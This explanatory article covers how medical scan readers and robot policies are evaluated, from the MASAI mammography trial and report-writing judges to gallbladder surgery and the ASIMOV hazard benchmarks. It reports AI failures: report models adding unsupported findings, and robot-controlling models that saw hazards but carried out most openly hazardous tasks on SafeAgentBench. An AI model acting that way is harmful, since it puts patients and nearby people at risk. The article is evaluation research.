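In a reader study, radiologists read the same scans with and without the AI system, usually several weeks apart so that they don't remember the cases. This measures the person and the system together, which can give a very different result from testing the system alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors who used GPT-4 on written cases scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74, although the model alone scored 92. It also reports experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A reader study therefore needs enough cases where the system makes mistakes.

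Reader studies also differ from ordinary work in how common cancer is. Half the scans in a study may show it, whereas breast screening finds cancer in about one in every 200 women. A radiologist who expects cancer in every second case is likely to look harder than one who has just read 150 normal mammograms.

In a silent trial, the system processes each new scan in a working hospital, but staff hide its output from the doctors and later compare it with the doctors' findings. This can reveal practical faults, such as a scanner that sends images in the wrong order, without affecting anybody's care. It cannot show how doctors would respond to the output. The hospital needs to decide in advance what to do if the system flags an urgent finding that the doctors have missed.

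Only a randomised trial directly tests whether patients do better with the system. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without it, so that the two groups are otherwise alike, and then compare their outcomes.

### The MASAI trial

The first randomised trial of AI in breast screening was Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with an AI system called Transpara. Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

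Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
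| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The study mainly tested whether screening with AI would result in more interval cancers. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of 1.18 was just below 1.20, so the AI method passed. According to Sánchez, screening with AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

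ecancer describes the result as a 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers, but the trial did not establish any reduction. The interval includes everything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. Interval cancers are so rare that a trial would need roughly a million women to have a good chance of confirming a 12 per cent reduction.

The higher share of cancers found at screening could reflect dangerous cancers that radiologists caught early, overdiagnosis, or both. Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two groups of this size, assigned by chance, should contain about the same number of women with cancer, so most of the other 65 cancers would probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis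 nor deaths from breast cancer. Later screening rounds should help, because the AI group should have fewer cancers next time if the extra ones were caught early.

The result applies only to screening in which at least one radiologist reads every mammogram. The radiologists in the trial were moderately to highly experienced, and the trial used one type of mammography machine. The result does not cover hospitals that let AI clear mammograms alone or add AI as a third reader after two radiologists, as in the ScreenTrustCAD study that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes.

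The MASAI result, obtained with Transpara 1.7, may not apply to later versions of the same software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on stored mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 per cent for version 1.7, but the two did equally well on interval cancers. In the Swedish workflow, a change like this would alter which women's mammograms a second radiologist reads.

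### Systems that write reports

Some newer systems write a draft report instead of giving a score. Comparing the draft with a reference report word by word can penalise a harmless rewording more than a dangerous error. For example, "the heart is not enlarged" and "normal heart size" share only one word but mean the same thing, while changing "left" to "right" alters a single word and could send a surgeon to the wrong lung.

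Corbière and colleagues, most of whom work for the medical AI company Raidium, use a language model as the judge. The model splits both reports into single findings, matches those that concern the same thing, and grades each difference by its clinical importance, which depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. For example, a draft that leaves out "no pulmonary embolism" has a critical error if the doctor suspected a blood clot in the lung, because the doctor's question goes unanswered. The omission is minor if nobody suspected a clot.

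They then compared 23 report-writing models with a fixed template that describes a normal patient and ignores the scan. Several of the chest X-ray models left fewer significant errors than the template. But the models for CT scans left significantly more errors than the template in 38 of 41 tests, mainly because they added findings that the reference report did not support. For 84 per cent of the scans in one dataset, one model, Merlin, reported that the womb had been removed. It did the same for 86 per cent of the patients whose reference reports described a prostate.

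Still, the comparison doesn't mean that hospitals should prefer the template. The count weighs a missed tumour and a false alarm equally if both are significant, so a template that never reports disease can do well in a group where most findings are normal, even though a doctor would find it useless. Some of the unsupported findings may also be real ones that the original radiologist left out.

In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three chest radiologists rated reports on 478 emergency patients without being told who or what had written them.

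| Report writer | Unacceptable, clinically significant misses | Usable with minor edits or none | Information the X-ray could not provide | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 5 words |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 10 words |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 275 words |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 19 words |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 46 words |
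| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 32 words |

AIRead's result is impressive, but at least one of the paper's authors is affiliated with its maker, Soombit.ai. Radiologists in training wrote many of the human reports. The raters could also often have guessed whether a person wrote a report, since few radiologists would write 275 words about a chest X-ray. The fourth column covers statements such as comparisons with earlier scans that the model never received. A collapsed lung that the model reported by mistake counts as an ordinary error and is not included.

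Each model wrote only one report per patient, so the study cannot show whether a second draft would have contained the same findings. In *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in detecting pulp stones*, a study of dental X-rays, ChatGPT gave the same answer in every repetition for only 62.5 per cent of the images, and Gemini for 37.5 per cent. A test of a report-writing model should therefore include several drafts for each scan and count the important findings that appear in some drafts but not in others.

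The judge also needs to be checked for consistency. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) ran Corbière and colleagues' method five times on the same pairs of reports. All five scores matched for only 10 per cent of the pairs with default settings, and for 82 per cent at temperature zero. Unless researchers control these settings, they may attribute the judge's variation to the report writer.

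### Deferring uncertain cases

Variation between answers can also be useful, because it may identify cases that a system should leave to a radiologist. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, asked GPT-4o 706 questions about medical images, 15 times each, and grouped the answers by meaning. They measured the spread of the answers as

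−Σ pᵢ log₁₀ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The result is zero if all 15 answers agree and about 1.18 if they all differ. When the researchers dropped every question with a spread above 0.3, accuracy rose from 51.7 per cent to 76.3 per cent, but only 334 questions were left.

Much of this gain came from dropping the harder kinds of question. In the larger of the two datasets, accuracy rose from 59 to 79 per cent, but nearly all the remaining questions were about the type of scan, its angle or the organ shown. This easier mixture alone would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to about 73 per cent, even if it had answered each kind of question no better than usual. Of the 125 questions about abnormalities, which matter most to a patient, 11 remained, and GPT-4o answered four correctly. A second model, GPT-4.1, kept 31 of the 125 because its answers were consistent, but 28 of those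 answers were wrong.

The limit of 0.3 is also lenient for a question with two possible answers. If a model answers "tumour" nine times and "no tumour" six times, the spread is 0.29, so the system would not pass the case to a radiologist.

No radiologist answered the rejected questions, so the study tested the filter but not the combination of person and machine. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing the combination. Its program uses past cases to learn when the AI's score is more reliable than a clinician's reading, and defers to the clinician otherwise. On stored British mammograms, it would have reduced false alarms by 25 per cent compared with two human readers, without missing more cancers. But the radiologists had read those mammograms as part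 of their normal work, and they might perform differently if they saw only the cases the program deferred to them.

Deferral therefore looks promising when it uses evidence about who is right in which cases. Disagreement between a model's own answers is weaker evidence and, like conformal prediction, cannot guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

### Approval and later updates

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise a scan reader before a company can sell it. Most go through clearance, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The evidence is often a test on stored scans, sometimes with a reader study. The FDA does not generally require a trial like MASAI.

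A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new clearance. Since 2022, the law has let a company instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the product. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan might let a company retrain its scan reader on images from a new scanner, provided that the new version still finds at least 90 per cent of tumours in a set of scans reserved for testing.

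This works only if the reserved scans stay independent. If a company tries 20 new versions on the same set and releases the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. The plan should therefore require new test cases from time to time.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already requires an outside body to assess most diagnostic software. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight, but an amending law has delayed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as medical devices.

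### Recalls and new hospitals

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 FDA-authorised AI devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. These figures leave out problems that nobody has noticed. A missed tumour may not be discovered for years, and doctors may not then connect it with the software.

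A system can also perform worse when it is used at a new hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. On new images from those hospitals, the area under the curve was 0.931, where guessing would give 0.5. At a third hospital, it was 0.815. The researchers also showed that networks could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from almost perfectly. Pneumonia was much more common in one of the two systems, so recognising the source of an X-ray helped the network to predict the diagnosis there, but not at other hospitals.

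The networks in that study are old, but a hospital that buys a scan reader today still has to find out whether it works there. A silent trial is a good start, but it may include few cancers. If a clinic screens 10,000 women a year and 50 have cancer, a reader that finds 45 has a measured detection rate of 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 79 to 96. The clinic could not tell from one year's results whether the true rate had fallen from 90 to 85 per cent. Clinics that use the same version of the reader can pool their results, as long as they also report them separately.

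Clinics can detect some problems sooner by tracking how often the system flags a scan. If it normally flags 80 in every 1,000 mammograms and flags 120 in the first 1,000 after a scanner upgrade, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The count doesn't show whether the extra flags are correct, but it gives the clinic a reason to have a radiologist check a sample of them that week, long before any interval cancers could appear.

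## How is this done for robots?

A doctor can check a scan reader's output before it affects the patient, but a robot's commands go straight to its motors. Factories have long dealt with this by keeping robots and people apart. In a typical cell, an arm welds the same seam on identical parts, which a clamp holds in the same place each time. A fence keeps people out, and opening the gate stops the arm.

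Repetition is a good test for such a machine. Engineers can send the arm to one point 30 times and measure how closely it returns. A spread of 0.1 millimetres is good evidence of how consistently the arm will position the next million welds, because it will make the same movement under the same conditions. The workers' safety depends mainly on the fence and the gate switch, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. In the Google DeepMind announcement *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) says that most robots still work on narrow, repetitive tasks.

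A learned policy that follows instructions has no fixed movement to repeat. Toyota Research Institute tested such policies in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). These policies take in camera images, the positions of two arms and a written instruction, then turn random numbers into a short series of movements, so two runs from the same scene can differ. If people also work beside the robot and hand it unfamiliar objects, no fence or clamp keeps conditions constant.

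### Three questions about one mug

In an invented example, a nurse asks a robot in a hospital kitchen to put the clean mug on the top shelf. A clean mug and a dirty one are on the counter. An assessor needs to know whether the robot understood the instruction, whether it completed the task, and whether it avoided causing harm while doing it.

| What the robot does | Right mug | Mug on the shelf | No harm |
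|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the dirty mug on the shelf | No | Yes | Yes |
| Puts the clean mug on the shelf but knocks hot soup over the nurse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Picks up the clean mug, then stops because the nurse is in the way | Yes | No | Yes |

A camera that only checks for a mug on the shelf would pass the first two runs and fail the third, which the nurse would probably mind least. Suppose 90 of 100 runs end with a mug on the shelf, but the mug is dirty in ten of those 90 and the arm hits somebody in another five of them. The success rate is 90 per cent, but the robot did what the nurse wanted in only 75 runs.

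The test scene must also be one where the robot can't pass without following the instruction. If the clean mug were the only one on the counter, a robot that ignored the nurse could still pass. The Toyota researchers designed one group of simulated breakfast tables so that different tasks start from similar-looking scenes, which forces a policy to use the instruction. They also found that cleaning the training data by removing idle moments from the start of recordings made a general policy more likely to begin a task nobody had requested.

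### Toyota's comparison of learned policies

A large behaviour model is a robot policy trained on many tasks at once. Toyota's models learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, and the researchers then trained copies further on single tasks. They used 1,800 real runs and more than 47,000 simulated ones to compare these copies with policies that had learned one task from scratch.

The real-world tests used 50 starting scenes for each task and condition. For each scene, the evaluator ran every policy once, in random order and without knowing which policy was running. Between runs, the evaluator laid a transparent picture of the starting scene over the live camera image and used it to put every object back in its place. Every policy therefore started from the same varied set of scenes. Some tests also changed the conditions, for example by using unfamiliar objects or a different robot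 station.

Combined across tasks, the fine-tuned models succeeded more often than the single-task policies in both normal and changed conditions. They also needed only a third to a fifth as much data on a task to match them. The results for individual tasks were less decisive:

| Tests | Comparisons in which the fine-tuned model was clearly better |
|---|---|
| Real robot, familiar tasks, normal conditions | 2 of 3 |
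| Real robot, familiar tasks, changed conditions | 2 of 5 |
| Simulation, familiar tasks, normal conditions | 3 of 16 |
| Simulation, familiar tasks, changed conditions | 10 of 16 |
| Real robot, new complex tasks, normal conditions | 2 of 5 |

These results show which training method works better, but not whether either policy is fit for a kitchen. The researchers made the tasks hard, aiming for success about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. Even 50 runs give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. If it succeeds in 25 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 37 to 63 per cent. The researchers warn that many robotics papers, which often use fewer runs, may be measuring statistical noise.

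A verdict of success or failure also doesn't show how far a robot got, so evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple or dropped it. Other staff rechecked about 27 per cent of the runs and disagreed with the original verdict in 2.3 per cent of those. The verdicts are accurate enough for comparing policies, but this much disagreement would be a serious problem for a claim that a robot fails once in 1,000 runs.

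The scores are a poor measure of harm. One task was to core an apple, take a knife out of its sheath, slice the apple, wipe the blade and put the knife away. A policy earns credit for each step it completes, so a robot could earn full marks even if it swung the knife through a space where somebody might be standing. A kitchen test would need separate limits on how the robot moves the knife near people.

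The study has two other limitations. A coding error scaled some of the training data wrongly, and the researchers found it only after the evaluation. A smaller check in simulation suggested that the error made little difference in normal conditions and the corrected model did better in changed ones. The researchers also did not measure how much results vary when the same model is trained again. An assessor should therefore treat a retrained policy as a new one, even if the developer used the same data and method.

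### Stopping a comparison early

Each real run takes a person's time, so experimenters would like to stop as soon as one policy is clearly better. But an ordinary statistical test assumes they chose the number of runs beforehand and will look at the result once. Suppose two policies are equally good, and an experimenter applies a test with a 5 per cent error limit ten times as the results come in, stopping at the first significant difference. The experimenter will wrongly declare one policy better about 19 per cent of the time. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that adding runs after an inconclusive result also invalidates an ordinary test.

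A sequential test avoids this by dividing the permitted risk of a false finding among all the checks of the results. In a simple version, experimenters plan 50 runs per policy and allow a risk of 1 per cent at the check after 10 runs, 1 per cent after 20 and 3 per cent after 50, so the total risk is at most 5 per cent. If the new policy succeeds in nine of its first ten runs and the old one in two, they can stop, because equally good policies would produce a gap this large less than 1 per cent of the time. If the new policy succeeds in seven and the old one in four, they have to continue.

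Snyder and colleagues' method, STEP, checks the results after every pair of runs. Rules fixed in advance determine, for each possible count of successes, whether to declare one policy better or continue testing. If the two policies are equally good, the rules keep the risk of wrongly declaring one better below a chosen limit, whatever their shared success rate. STEP needed up to 32 per cent fewer runs than the best earlier sequential methods. If two policies are almost equally good, it will usually reach the planned maximum number of runs without declaring either better.

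The Toyota study also used a sequential test for success rates. It limited the risk of a false finding to 5 per cent for each task, but not across all the tasks together. If 16 independent tasks each carried the full 5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one false finding would be 56 per cent. This matters for two odd results, in which the fine-tuned model did clearly worse than the single-task policy. When the task was to turn a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 runs, which is plainly a real fault. The researchers found no systematic cause for the poor result in stacking plates, so it could be due to chance.

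For certification, an assessor would compare a policy's success rate with a required rate instead of a rival policy's rate. Sequential tests can do that too. The assessor would have to set the required rate and the maximum number of runs before seeing the first result.

### Eight gallbladders

Most commercial surgical robots have no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, so a surgeon controls their movements. A team led by Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University built a robot that performs part of an operation on its own. *SRT-H* (2025) describes its two-level system, in which a planner writes short instructions, including corrections when something goes wrong, and a second policy turns them into movements.

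The robot completed a lengthy phase of gallbladder removal, though not the whole operation, on all eight gallbladders in the test without human intervention. The researchers had removed the gallbladders from pigs together with the livers, GDN Online reports.

Eight successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability. As with failure-free driving, the limit is the success rate p at which eight independent successes in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

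p = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

The result therefore shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is above about 69 per cent. A robot that failed on three organs in ten would still complete all eight about 6 per cent of the time. (The 3/n bound is too rough for so few trials and would give 62 per cent.) Showing with the same confidence that the success rate is above 95 per cent would take 59 organs without a failure.

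Counting smaller steps does not remove the problem. *ImitateCholec*, a dataset of robotic gallbladder operations on pig organs, divides the clipping and cutting phase into 17 tasks. Dividing the robot's work in the same way gives 8 × 17 = 136 completed tasks, which supports a success rate above about 97.8 per cent for each task. But a robot with a 97.8 per cent success rate on each task would complete all 17 in a row only about 69 per cent of the time.

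The calculation also applies only to organs like those in the test. A removed organ does not bleed or move as the patient breathes, and a living patient's gallbladder may be inflamed or scarred. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* notes that policies trained by imitation remain brittle in situations outside their training. A robot could also complete the task but damage the liver or cut close to a duct. The experiment is an advance in what a robot can do by itself, but a claim about patients would need tests that include bleeding, movement and scarring, and that record injuries as well as completed steps.

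### Questions about physical danger

Some dangers come from what a robot does with an object, however gently it moves. For example, it might hand a cup of hot coffee to a small child. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether AI models recognise such dangers. In the first version, from March 2025, two models gave the desired answer to about 90 per cent of questions based on hospital injury reports, according to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025).

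*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder version of the test, ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos, and 164 pictures with a physical limit that the model must respect. For example, a model may read that each arm can carry 10 kilograms and that it must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20, and then have to point out objects it can lift. The table gives results for the leading models as of September 2025.

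| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which injury is most likely? (text) | 92.3% correct, average of three large models |
| How would a given action change the risk? (text) | 74% correct for the best models |
| How severe would the likely injury be after the action? (text) | 66% correct for the best models |
| What was the last moment to prevent the injury? (video) | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
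| Which objects or places satisfy the physical limit? (pictures) | Limit violated in 38.6% of cases by the best model |

Newer models have replaced these, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the exact scores. The models were much better at naming a danger than at judging what an action would do about it. Two of them also scored 27 and 40 percentage points lower at recognising dangers in video than in text, and a robot has to work from video.

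Good answers are therefore poor evidence of safe actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, AgentSafe, many robot-controlling models could perceive a hazard but failed to plan and act safely. On SafeAgentBench, even the most cautious of eight systems refused only 10 per cent of openly hazardous tasks. Bad answers are more useful evidence, because a model that cannot identify bleach as poisonous cannot be relied on to keep it out of a mug. A direct test, which ASIMOV-2.0 did not include, would score several models on the questions, let each control the same robot, and check whether the models with better answers also caused fewer dangerous events.

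Google DeepMind introduced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July 2026. It comes closer to testing a robot's actions, because it tests a model that plans the robot's work and calls on a second model to move the motors. According to Parada, the benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe requests from the second model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. A planner could pass all of these tests and the second model could still grip a glass too hard. *ARC* (2026) also points out that the benchmark does not certify a whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

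The planner also has to track its progress on a task. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google DeepMind's newest planner placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It was better at finding key moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee poured at 50 millilitres per second, an illustrative rate, that error would leave the cup about 48 millilitres too full or too empty.

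Hansen and Xu also report that the planner halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as a research feature, "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the planner's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the planner for safety-critical work, for example in healthcare or transport. A hospital kitchen would therefore need a separate safety system, however well the planner scores on benchmarks.

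### Checking an instruction before the robot moves

A misunderstanding is easiest to correct before a robot arm moves. IO+'s *Does AI really do what you ask?* (2026) describes a method by Panagiotis Kalogeropoulos, a student at Fontys University of Applied Sciences in the Netherlands, and the researcher Herman Jurjus. A language model first translates the instruction into program code. The system evaluates the code, and people can approve or reject it. A panel of AI models also looks for ways the action could go wrong, such as a collision, and gives each a risk score. The robot may proceed only if the risk is below a set limit in both checks. Otherwise, a person has to decide.

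Code is easier to check than a sentence because it states exactly what the robot will attempt. A reviewer who reads that the robot will pick up the clean mug can confirm that this is what the nurse wanted. But the code can be right while the camera software mistakes the dirty mug for the clean one. Models on the panel may also miss the same errors, as two scan readers trained on the same images can. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a robot also check the state of its surroundings before it commits to an action. In the kitchen, it could check that the mug is empty before lifting it, and mark its choice on a screen for the nurse.

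Asking every time would soon annoy the nurse, so a robot needs a rule for when to ask. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes research on software assistants in which a program estimates how uncertain it is about what the user means and asks only when necessary. Suppose the nurse says "put the mug away", and the robot's software gives an 80 per cent probability to the shelf and 20 per cent to the dishwasher. If a mistake wastes ten minutes and a question takes half a minute, going straight to the shelf costs 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average, so the robot should ask. If p is the probability of the likeliest meaning, C the cost of a mistake and c the cost of a question that settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when

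(1 − p)C > c

Here the robot should ask unless it is at least 95 per cent sure. If a mistake could scald somebody, C is so large that the robot should nearly always ask. The rule fails when the software gives a high probability to the wrong meaning. At 99 per cent, for example, the robot will not ask about a mug. Testers therefore need to include ambiguous instructions and count how often the robot acts on the wrong meaning without asking.

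### Robot standards and machinery law

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, one for the robot and one for the complete installation. The current 2025 edition covers robots that work alongside people as well as those in fenced cells. One way to protect people is to limit how hard a robot can hit them. Another is to make the robot stop before anyone can reach it.

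The second method needs a minimum distance between the person and the arm. Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The person covers 0.64 metres in that time and the arm 0.25, so the system must react when they are at least 0.89 metres apart, plus an allowance for measurement errors. Toyota's policies carried out 0.8 seconds of movement before planning again from new images. If stopping depended on such a policy, the delay could add about 2.1 metres to this distance. A separate, faster sensor avoids this delay, and engineers can verify it conventionally. Control barrier functions can use a similar margin to slow the arm gradually.

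These measures protect the nurse from being hit, but they do not stop the robot from doing the wrong thing. An arm could stay below every force limit and still fill a patient's mug with cleaning fluid. The standard is also written for industry, so it does not cover robots that care for patients or work in homes.

Cutting the power to a robot that balances actively, such as a humanoid, may make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. A fixed arm avoids this problem because its brakes hold it in place. ISO has been developing a separate standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, ISO 25785-1, which was still an early draft in 2025. Even a good rule for stopping and falling safely would not show whether a humanoid had understood its instructions, and an industrial standard would not establish what is safe around children or frail patients.

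The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" if they use machine learning to perform a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping a robot arm. It also requires that self-evolving control systems keep a machine within its defined task and movement space, and that people can correct the machine at any time.

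The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a system that keeps learning in use, but manufacturers could argue that a network with frozen weights no longer evolves. A narrow reading would exempt many of the person detectors that most need outside assessment. The focus on safety functions leaves another gap. If a conventional sensor stops the arm when someone comes close, the manufacturer can argue that the learned policy performs no safety function, even though it still controls which mug the arm picks up and what is poured into it.
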